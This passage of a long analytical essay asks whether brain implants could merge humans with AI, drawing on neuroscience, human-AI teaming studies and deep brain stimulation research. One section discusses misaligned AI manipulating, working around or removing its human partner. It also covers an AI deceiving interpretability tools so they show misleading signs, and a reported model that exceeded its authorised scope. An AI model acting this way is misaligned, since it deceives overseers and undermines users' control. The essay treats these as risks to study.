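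An added layer that used patterns the brain already produces might fit in quickly but would offer less that was new, while one that represented things in an unfamiliar way would need long training. A very fast machine might also have to wait for the cortex to go through its usual sequence. However, these experiments all concern the motor cortex, and the areas involved in reasoning could be more or less flexible.

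### How much an adult brain rearranges itself

For decades, many neuroscientists believed that losing an arm caused a large reorganisation of the adult brain. They thought the area for the missing hand lay idle until the area for the face took it over. If the cortex reassigned itself so readily, it might also devote an area to a machine.

Hunter Schone and colleagues tested this directly in 2025. They scanned three people before a planned arm amputation and several times afterwards, up to five years later in one case. The participants moved their fingers in the scanner before surgery and tried to move the missing fingers after it. The brain activity looked much the same, and the brain's lip area had not taken over its hand area. The sample was small, but earlier studies had mostly compared amputees with other people, so they could not show how any one person's brain had changed.

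The finding fits with the success of implants in people paralysed for years, but it suggests that spare cortex is unlikely to reorganise itself around an AI.

Adults can gain an ability without such a takeover, as experiments with extra limbs show. In 2021 Paulina Kieliba and colleagues gave 20 people a robotic "Third Thumb", worn beside the little finger and controlled by pressing with the big toes. After five days' practice, they could use one hand to pick up several objects, or to hold a cup and stir it. Brain scans showed that the areas for the natural fingers of that hand had become slightly less distinct from one another. This effect seemed to have faded in those who were scanned again a week or more later.

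The thumb worked because its users controlled it with their toes, which they could spare while sitting or standing. Giulia Dominijanni and colleagues describe a "neural resource allocation problem", in which an extra limb needs some of the brain's existing capacity, but the person should not lose the use of the part that supplies it. An AI layer would make this problem harder, since nobody knows which part of the cortex could communicate with a machine without doing its present work less well.

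Experiments that give the brain a new kind of input have had more success. In 2013 Eric Thomson and colleagues put an infrared sensor on rats' heads and connected it to the area of cortex that handles touch from the whiskers. At first, the rats behaved as if something had touched their faces. After about a month, they swept their heads from side to side to find infrared lights, and the same area still responded to whisker touch.

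In a 2015 study, Maria Dadarlat and colleagues taught monkeys to interpret electrical stimulation of the cortex. The stimulation came through eight electrodes, in patterns that indicated where an invisible target was. The patterns meant nothing to the monkeys at first, so the researchers paired them with a visual cue. Eventually, the monkeys could reach the target with stimulation alone, and when they had both signals, they combined them for greater accuracy.

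This is direct evidence for one of Sotala and Valpola's ideas, that a brain can learn what an artificial signal means by experiencing it alongside a familiar one. But the signal conveyed a direction and a distance, which the monkeys' brains could already represent. Bostrom could also reply that a screen would have given them the same information, as the visual cue did.

### Devices that help to form memories

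Memory prostheses are harder to compare with a screen because they work inside a brain circuit. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues tried a method like the one in Bostrom's rat example on people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in the hippocampus to locate the source of their seizures.

The patients saw a picture and shortly afterwards had to pick it out from several others. A computer recorded neurons in two connected parts of the hippocampus and learned how activity in the first predicted activity in the second when the patient remembered correctly. While the patient looked at a new picture, the computer calculated the pattern the second part should produce and delivered it as electrical pulses. Short-term memory improved by about 37 per cent over the patients' usual performance. In a test of longer-lasting memory, the improvement was about 35 per cent.

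In 2024 Brent Roeder and colleagues, from the same research programme, tried something closer to writing specific content into the brain. They worked out a stimulation pattern for each of several picture categories, such as animals or buildings, and tested the patterns in 14 patients. Memory changed noticeably in only about a fifth of cases, sometimes for the worse. Results were better in patients whose memory was already poor and who received stimulation on both sides of the brain.

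These devices come closest to an added layer of any that researchers have tried in people. They make a picture easier to remember without the patient having to receive or interpret a message. But the 2018 device imitated what the patient's own hippocampus did on its more successful attempts. It supplied no new information, so it could not have made anyone remember a picture they had never seen. The participants also had a disease that often damages memory, so their gains may not carry over to healthy people.

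### When a connection makes one mind

If a machine could think for itself, connecting it to a brain might produce one mind or leave two in the same head. Sotala and Valpola look for an answer in split-brain patients, whose corpus callosum was surgically cut to control severe epilepsy.

In the 1960s, Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga began experiments on patients whose main connection between the two halves of the brain had been cut. Researchers flashed a picture to the left of the point where a patient was looking, so that only the right half of the brain received it. The patient would say he had seen nothing, because speech usually depends on the left half. Yet his left hand, which the right half controls, could pick out the matching object. Sotala and Valpola conclude that cutting the connection leaves two conscious minds. If so, a sufficiently rich connection between two brains should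 merge their minds into one.

Later work makes the first step less certain. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues reported on two split-brain patients who could indicate whether and where something had appeared anywhere in their field of view, equally well in speech or with either hand. But they could not compare a picture on the left with one on the right. Pinto's team thought the patients' perception was divided but their consciousness was not. Others suspect that information passed between the two halves through deeper parts of the brain, which the surgeons had left intact, or through cues from small movements.

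The connection may not need to be complete, either. In 2025, Tyler Santander and colleagues reported on a patient whose surgery had left only about a centimetre of the corpus callosum, at the back. Brain scans showed that the two halves of this patient's brain were as well coordinated as those of people who had not had surgery, unlike those of patients with a complete cut. A tenth of the corpus callosum would contain at least 20 million fibres. But the two halves had developed together, so a small remnant may be enough to maintain a union but not to create one.

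Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006 with their heads joined, are the nearest thing to a natural experiment in joining brains. A bridge of tissue connects their thalami, which relay signals from the senses to the cortex. Their family and doctors report that each can sense some of what the other sees, feels and tastes. The New York Times Magazine described in 2011 how Tatiana, who disliked ketchup, tried to scrape it off her own tongue while Krista was eating it.

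The twins share sensations but disagree about which ones are pleasant. They have separate personalities, and each calls herself "I". Much of the evidence comes from informal tests and family accounts, and we can't tell from one pair of twins what every such connection would do. But if the reports are right, two people can exchange experiences all their lives without becoming one person.

This counts against the idea that a fast enough connection to an AI would automatically make the AI part of its user. She might instead be like Tatiana, receiving impressions from a partner whose preferences she did not share. The halves of an ordinary brain may be united because they constantly influence each other's interpretations, as the theory of biased competition suggests. An AI and the cortex might have to influence each other in the same way, with the cortex able to override the AI, before the user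 experienced the AI's conclusions as her own thoughts.

### Interfaces grown from living neurons

Living cells might make enough connections if electrodes cannot. On 17 November 2026, Neuralink received a US patent for an interface made of neurons grown outside the body. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) explains that a surgeon would place the cells on the surface of the cortex, forming a new layer that the patent calls "layer zero". Over several weeks, the cells would grow fibres down into the brain and connect with its own neurons.

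The machinery would stay outside the tissue. Genetic changes would make the new cells glow when active, so a camera could read them. The changes would also make the cells respond to light, so a lamp could switch them on. The cells would pass the signal to the brain through the connections they had grown. The patent also covers a version that links the cells to electrodes.

Neuralink tested the idea in mice with neurons from mouse embryos. The graft doubled in thickness in two weeks and then stopped growing. At first, all the cells fired together in slow waves, but after about four weeks their activity looked much like that of ordinary cortex. Eleven mice learned to change the pitch of a tone by controlling selected cells in the graft, with water as a reward, and as a group did better than chance by the third day. Sending signals into the graft was less reliable. Only three of seven mice learned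 to respond well enough to light signals, and they took 21 days on average. According to the patent, this was because so few of the cells took up the light-sensitive gene.

Science Corporation, which makes the PRIMA eye implant, has a similar design. Two of the patent's inventors, Max Hodak and Alan Mardinly, left Neuralink and founded the company in 2021. Its researchers reported in a November 2024 preprint that they had placed a grid of about 90,000 tiny wells, each holding one mouse neuron, face down on a mouse's brain. After three weeks, around half the wells still contained labelled neurons. Five of nine mice learned to report when the researchers activated the cells, and they learned as fast as mice whose own neurons responded to light. According to Inside BCI, Hodak hopes to test a device of this kind in a person within 16 months.

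Living cells could ease two of the problems in this section, because they form connections without anyone pushing a wire into the brain and each cell can connect with many others. But 90,000 neurons are less than a two-thousandth of the number of fibres in the corpus callosum, and only half of them seem to have survived. Cells from a donor might also provoke an immune response, and a graft that made the wrong connections would be harder to remove than an electrode.

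It is less clear that new cells would help a brain understand a machine. The AI could send signals through the graft, but the host would still have to learn what they mean. Age may matter too. In 2022 researchers led by Sergiu Pașca at Stanford University transplanted small clumps of human brain tissue into newborn rats. The tissue responded when they moved the rats' whiskers, and activating it with light could prompt trained rats to seek water. They had chosen newborns because the animals' circuits were still forming, whereas most people who want to merge with AI will be adults.

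### A test for an added layer

To show that a device had become part of someone's thinking, researchers would have to rule out that the person was just getting good advice from it. Suppose a volunteer sorts photographs of two beetle species so alike that she gets only 60 per cent right. An implant reads activity in her visual cortex as she looks. An AI uses that activity to work out which species she is seeing, and the implant then sends a weak signal to an area involved in recognising objects. With the implant on, she gets 80 per cent right.

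A soft tone in her ear could have told her the AI's answer just as well. The researchers should therefore train a second group with tones. Both groups need the same amount of training, because people can learn to respond to a familiar tone almost automatically. The researchers should then ask both groups to remember a string of digits while they sort. Someone who has to notice and interpret a tone should do worse when her attention is elsewhere. If the tone group fell to 65 per cent while the implant group stayed near 80, the implant would be doing more than delivering a message.

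The researchers could also turn the implant off on random trials without telling her. If it worked as part of her own recognition, she would do worse on those trials but couldn't tell which they were. Some trials should use the same pulses with the AI's answers shuffled, to control for the effects of stimulation itself.

Influence would also have to run in both directions. Suppose the researchers tell her, but not the AI, that one species is now ten times as common as the other. Her judgement should shift towards the common species. A device that had joined in her thinking would pick up this new expectation from her brain activity and shift its answers on doubtful photographs too, but not on clear ones. If it kept sending the same answers, it would still be an adviser, even if she never noticed its input.

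Finally, she would have to use what the implant contributed for something it had not been trained to do. The researchers might teach her that one species eats roses and the other eats potatoes, then ask which garden each beetle probably came from. If she could combine this new fact with the implant's contribution as easily as with things she had learned herself, the contribution would have become available to the rest of her thinking. The implant would have added only a reflex if she could name the species but not work out the garden.

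## Whether the human part would go on contributing and deciding

The AI in a merged person would keep improving while her brain stayed much as it was. Her work might eventually stop improving the results. She might also lose her say over what the pair did. Either could happen without the other. A hospital patient may choose a treatment without contributing any medical knowledge, and an adviser may contribute a great deal to a decision that someone else makes.

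### How chess teams fared as engines improved

Chess players have partnered with computers since 1998, the year after the world champion Garry Kasparov lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov recalls hoping that a partnership would give "a synthesis of the best of man and machine". He tried it in a match against Veselin Topalov in which each player used a computer. They drew 3–3, and Kasparov concluded that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

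In 2005 a website held a chess tournament that anyone could enter with any mix of people and computers. Hydra, a chess supercomputer, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. But the winners were two American amateurs running three computers. *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess* quotes Kasparov as saying that their skill at "coaching" the machines to look deeply into positions made up for their opponents' better understanding of chess and faster hardware.

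The computer scientist Kenneth Regan later checked whether such teams played better than computers alone. For *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, he used a 2013 chess program, Stockfish 4, to judge 850 team performances from 2005 to 2008, the teams' best years, and about as many by computers in the same period. The teams chose the move Stockfish rated best more often than the computers did, and had 85 of the top 100 performances on that measure. But when he ranked performances by the average size of their errors, the teams did slightly worse than the computers.

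Players in correspondence chess can use engines and have days for each move. In a forum discussion, *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*, one contributor quotes Jon Edwards, then the world champion, as saying that computers do not plan well. In one game of the championship final, Edwards spent 38 moves forcing his opponent to push a single pawn, a sequence he believed no computer would find, but the game ended in a draw. Another contributor replied that Edwards had not won any game in that final by better play, because one beaten opponent had entered the wrong move and another had quit the tournament. The next final, which began in 2022, had at least 126 draws and, by one count, no wins.

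ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* says that people and engines still research openings together, although ChessBase sells databases of such games. The draws make people's contribution hard to judge, because if a good engine almost never loses, a person could improve its moves without changing any results. One contributor to the forum suggested having 100 correspondence players face the top engines, with a limit on everyone's computing time. Without such a test, it seems most likely that people helped a great deal when engines had obvious weaknesses, but now rarely affect who wins.

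### When people make an AI's answers worse

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, looked for the same pattern in other kinds of work. They pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference in standard deviations so that they could compare results from different tests, such as a test of doctors and a test of students.

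On average, teams of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. Working together improved on people's results by 0.46 when they were better than the AI, but lowered the AI's results by 0.54 when it was better. Teams also did worse at choosing between set options than at creating something, such as a text or an image. Creative tasks showed an average gain of 0.19, but this came from only 34 comparisons and could have been due to chance.

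Two of the experiments had the same design and used an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was less accurate than the AI alone. In the other, people identifying birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI.

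A rough calculation supports this. If the person's mistakes with the hotel reviews were independent of the AI's, both would be wrong in 12 per cent of cases (0.45 × 0.27), and at least one would be right in the other 88 per cent. The teams were right in only 69 per cent. With the birds, at least one would be right in 95 per cent of cases, and the teams came much closer to that figure.

These experiments mostly predate today's chatbots, so their averages describe older AI systems. But if people mainly help when they are better than the AI at a task, they will help with fewer tasks as AI improves.

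Newer trials in medicine fit this pattern. In a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Ethan Goh and colleagues tested 92 doctors on managing patients in written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than doctors with their usual reference sources, and took about two minutes longer per case. They scored about the same as GPT-4 alone, but that comparison was imprecise, so they may have done slightly better or worse.

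Members of the public did much worse. Andrew Bean and colleagues gave almost 1,300 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong. The chatbots alone named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than people using the methods they would normally use at home. Many chatbot users left out important symptoms, and some ignored a correct suggestion.

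Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) found that an AI assistant made 991 people's forecasts 24 to 28 per cent more accurate, compared with a control group that had a weaker assistant. As in Goh's trial, people benefited from the AI. Schoenegger's earlier work found a gain from human input too. Averaging a human crowd's forecasts with an AI's gave better predictions than showing the AI the crowd's view and letting it revise its own.

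Averaging can work even when one side is much less accurate. Suppose a person and an AI estimate the same number, neither errs consistently in one direction, and their mistakes are independent. If a is the AI's typical error, h is the person's and w is the weight on the person's estimate, the typical error of the combination is

√((1 − w)²a² + w²h²)

This is smallest when w = a² ÷ (a² + h²). The table sets the AI's own error at 1.

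| Person's error compared with the AI's | Best weight on the person | Combined error at the best weight | Combined error at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 times | 20% | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| 4 times | 6% | 0.97 | 2.06 |
| 10 times | 1% | 0.995 | 5.02 |

A person whose errors are four times as large as the AI's can still improve the result by 3 per cent, but only if her estimate gets very little weight. If it counts as much as the AI's, the error doubles.

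### What a faster link would change

Some of these are failures of communication, and a faster link might help with them. Someone in Bean's study who forgot to mention a stiff neck might have contributed more, and done better, if an implant had passed on to the AI everything she was imagining about the illness.

A faster link would help the people judging hotel reviews less, because they had already seen the AI's answer and needed to know when to believe it. Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average, and sending the same information through an implant would probably not change that. Doctors who only matched GPT-4 might reach the same score sooner with a faster link. That would be useful, but any fixed saving in time matters less as AI gets faster.

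An added layer could reduce what the person contributes. Her estimate is useful partly because she makes different mistakes from the AI. The Conversation gives the example of an airport guard with an implant that scans faces. A tiny change to an image can make a machine mistake a person for a bicycle, but it would not fool the guard. If the implant's output felt like her own judgment, she might stop noticing when it was wrong. In the averaging example, the person improves the result only if the correlation between her errors and the AI's is below a ÷ h, or 0.25 for someone with four times the AI's error. The more an AI shaped her thinking, the harder it would be to stay under that limit.

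Researchers could test whether the human contribution lasts by repeating the same contest with each new generation of AI. The merged person would compete against the AI alone, given the same time and computing power, and against a pair of AIs in which the second did the person's job. The pair is needed because any second opinion can catch mistakes, even one from another AI. If the merged person kept winning as the AI improved, particularly on problems new to both, the human part would be adding something that more software could not easily replace. Gutoreva and colleagues suggest measuring how far people's conclusions differ from the AI's suggestions under matched conditions. This would help, but researchers would also need to check whether the differing conclusions were accurate.

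### An arm that finishes the movement

In existing interfaces, AI already helps to work out what the user wants and to carry it out. Johannes Lee, Jonathan Kao and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles tested such an AI "copilot" in *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025). Four people wore a cap that recorded brain activity through the scalp, without surgery. One was a man paralysed from the waist down, who controlled the system by attempting to move his legs.

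In a cursor task, the copilot improved one volunteer's performance almost fourfold. The volunteers also steered a robotic arm over a table with four blocks and four crosses. A camera and an image-recognition program located the blocks and crosses, and the arm automatically picked up or put down a block when it came within 2.54 centimetres of the centre of a block or cross. The results table gives the number of attempts in which each person moved a single block to its target.

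| Participant | Without the copilot | With the copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysed man | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| First participant without paralysis | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| Second participant without paralysis | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Third participant without paralysis | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

According to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), the paralysed man moved all four blocks in about six and a half minutes with the copilot, and could not complete the task without it. Two other paralysed volunteers did not go on to the main experiment because the decoder could not read their attempted leg movements well enough.

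In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), the bioengineer Eduardo Fernández calls the study a proof of concept, with one patient and no control group, and says the AI helps "without taking control away from the user". That seems fair for this task, because the researchers had told participants which block to move and could check what the arm did. But the arm once picked up the wrong block. To choose a block, the software scored each one by its distance and by the direction of the user's decoded movement, then acted on the highest score. At home, nobody specifies the right cup in advance, so an onlooker could not tell whether the arm had made a mistake or the user had changed her mind.

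Software that guesses intentions can succeed more often while paying less attention to the user. Imagine a woman who cannot speak. She wants water at breakfast on 80 per cent of days and tea on the rest, and her decoder identifies the right drink 60 per cent of the time. One morning it reads "tea". A system that also knows her habits would compare the two explanations:

- She wants tea and the decoder is right: 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12
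- She wants water and the decoder is wrong: 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32

Water is still the better guess, so the system brings her water every day. It is right 80 per cent of the time, compared with 60 for the decoder alone. But she never gets tea, and her brain signals have no effect on what it brings. They can change its choice only if the decoder is right more often than a guess based on her habits. With a decoder that was right 90 per cent of the time, she would usually get tea when she wanted it, so a better implant would give her more influence over the choice as well as making the system more accurate.

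Tests of a copilot should therefore examine unusual choices separately. Before each attempt, users could record what they wanted to do where the AI couldn't access it. Researchers could then count how often the system carried out choices that went against the user's habits.

The same thing can happen with words. Bradford Smith, the third person to receive a Neuralink implant, has ALS and cannot speak. Fox News' *Brain implant enables ALS patient to communicate using AI* reports that the chatbot Grok helps him write responses and suggests witty replies. Futurism's *Nonverbal Elon Stan* relays a concern from MIT Technology Review that this makes it hard to distinguish what he means from what Grok suggests. Suppose someone picks one of four suggested replies, each 30 words long. The choice takes 2 bits of information, while the reply contains about 150 bits by Shannon's estimate of one bit per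 character. The AI has therefore supplied nearly all of the message, though the user chose it. This may be worthwhile for someone who types slowly, especially if he can edit the text, and people without implants accept suggested replies too.

Users seem to care how much control they keep. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* notes that highly automated systems can outperform direct brain control, but that users preferred more control. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues, 2026) describes kitchen robots with three settings, from assisted steering to full automation. Such settings let users decide how much help to accept, provided the system can read their choice reliably.

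### Why merging presupposes an aligned AI

A copilot that brings the wrong drink has misjudged what its user wants, but an AI with its own goals might guess correctly and still do something else. Such an AI would have a reason to remove a human partner who could interfere with its plans, or to work around her, persuade her or change what she wanted. niplav concludes that merging can help only if the AI is already aligned, so merging would not be what made it safe.

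The argument assumes an AI that pursues its goals as far as it can. An AI that did a limited job and then stopped would have less reason to interfere with anyone, though niplav points out that nobody has worked out exactly how to specify such an AI. Supporters could also reply that a human partner might notice bad behaviour early, before the AI was capable enough to get round her. That is possible, but she would then be only a temporary safeguard, and she would still need some way to correct what she noticed. Keeping AI within limits is also a practical problem. In September 2026 OpenAI reportedly shelved a model because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

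An implant that writes to the brain would give a misaligned AI a more direct way to influence its human partner. People have some defences against lies and flattery because they deal with other people who try to manipulate them. niplav argues that the brain has no comparable defence against hostile signals sent straight to its neurons. Limiting an implant to a few bits and one small region might not be enough protection, because brain regions affect one another. Present devices produce sensations of touch and spots of light, so an AI could do little to manipulate someone through them. The danger would grow as implants became better able to affect judgement, which an added layer is meant to do.

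Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) worry about AI models trained on brain recordings that could act within milliseconds, before users knew they had been influenced. A system that detects unconscious preparation for a movement could guide a robotic arm smoothly, but it might also steer its user towards choices that benefit somebody else. The three researchers want such systems to owe users the same duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality that lawyers owe clients, with a "guardian model" to help enforce them. Legal duties would give companies a reason to build safer devices, but the guardian model would have to be reliable. Users could hardly complain about an influence they never noticed, so courts would need technical records that a third party could check.

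Gutoreva and colleagues think a person and an AI should regulate each other as parts of one system, and they reject the idea that safety comes from controlling AI from outside. The person would set goals and make value judgements, while the AI found patterns in large amounts of information, gave reasons for its conclusions and indicated how uncertain it was. This could be good practice with a well-behaved AI, because it gives people a reason to keep using their judgement. But they also argue that AI shapes what people notice before conscious thought begins, at a level ordinary oversight can't reach. If so, a person would struggle to correct an AI that kept her from noticing important things.

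### What a read-only implant would give up

One answer is to let the implant read the brain but never write to it. niplav accepts that this would prevent a direct takeover through the neurons, although an AI might still learn about human psychology more quickly.

It could still influence the user through a screen or a speaker, and with access to brain recordings it could see which messages affected her most. Even someone inspecting an AI's inner workings might be influenced. niplav describes an AI that understands the tools people use to examine it and changes itself so that they display something misleading, such as signs that it suffers from its lack of freedom. Bhattacharjee and colleagues mention two headbands, from FRENZ and Elemind, that monitor the brain during sleep and respond with sounds, trying to change a person's state without stimulating the brain electrically. A safety rule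 would therefore have to cover everything connected to the implant.

A read-only implant would also lack much of what supporters want. It could send words or pictures out faster, which Musk says is the most urgent need. But it could not serve as his tertiary layer, which has to affect the user's thinking, and it would make gradual replacement impossible. A compromise would be to let the implant write to the brain for one narrow purpose. For example, engineers could connect the stimulating electrodes only to the area for touch and limit the current in hardware, so that a software update could not remove the limit. That would suit a person who wanted to feel a robotic hand. It would do almost nothing for someone who wanted help with her reasoning, because the connections she would need are ones an AI could abuse, so they would be left out.

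### Pressure to remove the slow part

Competition could push people out even if every AI were perfectly obedient. A contributor to *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess* gives the example of automated share trading, where systems react in less than 10 milliseconds. A person needs about 250, even if she approves every trade the moment she sees it. An implant could save her the time it takes to press a key, but she would still have to perceive and judge the trade, and a firm that waited for her would lose to one that didn't.

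In slower work, a firm has to compare the mistakes a person catches with the delay and the new mistakes she causes. Suppose an AI drafts contracts and gets 5 per cent of them wrong, at a cost of $10,000 each. A reviewer catches half of these errors, but also spoils 1 per cent of the good contracts at the same cost, and each review costs $100. Per contract, the firm gains

$250 − $95 − $100 = $55

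so it keeps her. If the AI's error rate falls to 1 per cent, the result is

$50 − $99 − $100 = −$149

and the firm would save money by letting her go. An implant that made her reviews instant and free would still leave a loss of $49, because she would spoil more contracts than she rescued. To keep her job she would have to become more accurate, and speed alone would not do that.

The law might require a human reviewer anyway, or clients might insist on one. But if she approved everything because the AI was usually right, she would contribute very little and decide only in name. The Conversation raises a similar problem for weapons. The obvious job for a human brain there is to check that decisions are ethical, yet the machine may base them on more data than any brain could take in.

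Making a decision a hundred times faster is worth little when it takes a long time to find out whether it was right. Another contributor to the chess discussion gives the examples of hiring someone, designing a product and choosing whom to marry. There is also little data from which an AI could learn to make such decisions. The contributor who raised share trading agreed that a large company with a human chief executive might therefore outcompete one run entirely by AI, but thought that a military drone would probably do better without a human in the loop. Even on this optimistic view, only a few of the company's 100,000 employees would make such decisions.

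People have a more secure role where their own wishes determine the right answer. An AI may know better than a patient how likely an operation is to work, but whether six more months of life are worth the pain depends on what she cares about. She could tell the hospital that without an implant, if someone asked and waited for her answer. A hospital in a hurry might prefer to predict her answer, and having more brain data would make that easier to justify.

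## What implants have done to their users' sense of self

Many thousands of patients have lived with electrodes in their brains. Researchers have tested some of them and asked whether they still felt like themselves. The answers depend a good deal on the device. A deep brain stimulator sends current into the brain, while most newer implants, including Neuralink's, only record. An advisory implant records and also gives its users information about their own brains.

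### What deep brain stimulation does to thinking

Doctors use deep brain stimulation (DBS) mainly for Parkinson's disease, which makes movement slow, stiff and shaky. A surgeon places electrodes deep in the brain, and a pulse generator under the skin sends current through them. Bostrom cited the effects of DBS on verbal fluency and attention as a reason for healthy people to avoid implants, and newer evidence supports part of that warning.

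In *Neuropsychological outcomes comparing deep brain stimulation and best medical treatment*, Ning, Lv and colleagues (2026) pooled ten reports of randomised trials with 1,274 patients. Patients with stimulators declined more in verbal fluency than those on the best drug treatment. Verbal fluency is tested by asking people to name, for example, as many animals or words beginning with S as they can in a limited time. Patients with stimulators also did worse at naming the ink colour of a word such as "red" printed in blue, which requires ignoring the word itself. The two groups did not differ significantly in reading words, naming plain colours, flexible problem-solving, overall cognition, depression or anxiety. The trials were far from ideal because patients knew whether they had had surgery, and often the testers did too.

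*Declining verbal fluency after DBS in Parkinson's disease* cites three earlier analyses that put the loss of fluency at about half a standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, a patient in the middle of the group would fall to about the 31st percentile. Recovery from surgery does not seem to fully explain the loss, because Bucur and Papagno (2022), in *Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease*, found a drop of similar size 12 to 36 months after surgery in patients' ability to name things from a category.

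Nobody has established the cause. It could be the electrical current, tiny injuries along the electrode's path, the electrode's position, or the cuts in medication that usually follow surgery. The cause matters for merging because injuries from an equally deep implant could do the same harm even if it only recorded, whereas any harm from the current would be limited to devices that write to the brain.

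### Patients who felt like someone else

A patient could lose a few words a minute without feeling any different, so researchers have also interviewed patients. In 2017 the philosopher Frederic Gilbert and colleagues published interviews with 17 DBS patients under the title "I miss being me". One patient said, "I felt like I had lost my true self". Another said "I wasn't me" about a day when doctors had turned up the stimulation.

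Some people who felt changed did not regret it. In *Clarifying the Normative Significance of 'Personality Changes' Following Deep Brain Stimulation*, Pugh (2020) explains that Gilbert's team described two kinds of estrangement. In the "deteriorative" kind, patients feel powerless as their character slips away. In the "restorative" kind, the change brings back parts of who they were before the illness.

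Families notice changes too. In *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life*, patients and relatives described people who had become impulsive, irritable, euphoric or selfish. One man began crying at emotional films. Some of these changes passed within months, while others lasted. Yet one patient called himself a cyborg but did not feel alienated from himself.

Doctors who use DBS for a psychiatric illness want it to change how the patient thinks and feels. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* argues that a change in the person may be part of recovery, because patients with weaker obsessions are freer to act on their own wishes. It can also be hard to say which self the treatment should preserve. In *Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression*,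 one woman's carer said before the surgery that the woman had once been independent and fiery but now made no decisions. If her character after surgery were compared with the weeks before it, that passivity would be treated as normal for her.

### Whether the claims outran the evidence

Gilbert came to think that other writers were making too much of such stories. *Deflating the “DBS causes personality changes” bubble* (Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen, 2018) reviewed more than 1,500 articles and found that ethicists increasingly treated harm to personality and identity as an established effect of DBS, though few studies of patients supported this. According to *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes* (Kubu, Ford and colleagues, 2019), only 21 of the 64 relevant studies identified changes, and the reviewers thought just eight of those offered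 significant evidence.

Kubu and her colleagues, several of whom work with DBS patients, point out that Parkinson's disease affects brain regions involved in emotion and judgement, and that its drugs can cause compulsive gambling or hallucinations. They suspect that many "personality changes" are side effects that doctors can remove by adjusting the stimulator. The patient who said "I wasn't me" also said the problem was "fixable".

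That is reassuring for patients, although even a temporary change affects them while it lasts. It is less reassuring for merging with AI. A doctor can turn down a stimulator and still leave enough current to control a tremor. But if an added AI layer improved someone's judgement by altering how she weighed things, the same signals might produce both the benefit and the unwanted change.

*Deflating the Deep Brain Stimulation Causes Personality Changes Bubble* (2020), the reviewers' answer to their critics, warned that unfounded claims could frighten patients away from a useful treatment. But it said that unintended changes remained a critical concern and that researchers needed better ways to measure them.

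The most careful study since then, by Kubu's group, is *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation* (Merner, Frazier and colleagues, 2024). It asked people with Parkinson's which three of their characteristics they most feared losing. The patients and someone close to them rated those characteristics before surgery, then six and twelve months later. Among the 49 pairs who finished, average ratings rose. By their own ratings, 23 patients had a marked increase in at least one characteristic, and four had a marked decrease. Partners and relatives gave similar ratings, and the improvement did not correlate with how much the patients' movement improved.

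This is good evidence that DBS does not usually take away what patients value most in themselves. It is weaker evidence about whether DBS adds new traits. A man who feared losing his kindness might remain kind but become reckless with money, and his ratings would not show the change. The study also had no comparison group.

A smaller study had more negative results. In *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues (2025) asked 17 DBS patients and their relatives how the patients had changed since treatment began, typically about four years earlier. Twelve patients said they had become less outgoing, and 14 relatives said the patient had become more anxious or emotionally unstable. Eight patients thought they had become more agreeable, but several relatives thought the patient had become less so, which suggests that a user's own account may not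 be enough to judge these changes.

But the researchers also questioned 15 patients who received their medicine through a pump and had no electrodes in the brain. Ten of these said they had become less organised and self-disciplined, and 11 of their relatives reported more emotional instability. Since both groups described unwelcome changes, the advancing disease or its drugs may explain much of what the DBS patients noticed. Researchers would need randomised trials that measured personality to separate these causes. In *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021) name the lack of such trials as a general weakness of this research.

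### Patient 6

The strongest report of a person merging with an implant involves a device that sent no current into the brain. In a trial that began in 2010, surgeons in Australia gave 15 people with severe epilepsy an implant from the American company NeuroVista. Electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded its activity, and a wire through the neck carried the data to a unit under the collarbone, which transmitted it to a hand-held device. Software trained on each patient's recordings looked for patterns that tended to come before a seizure. When it found one, the hand-held device warned the patient with lights and sounds, so they could take medication or get somewhere safe.

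The trial's main report, published in *The Lancet Neurology* in 2013, estimated that the software would predict between 65 and 100 per cent of seizures in the patients for whom it worked well enough to switch on the warnings. Standard questionnaires showed no significant change after four months. *Embodiment and Estrangement* (Gilbert, Cook and colleagues, 2017), which draws on interviews with six of the patients, describes much more varied experiences.

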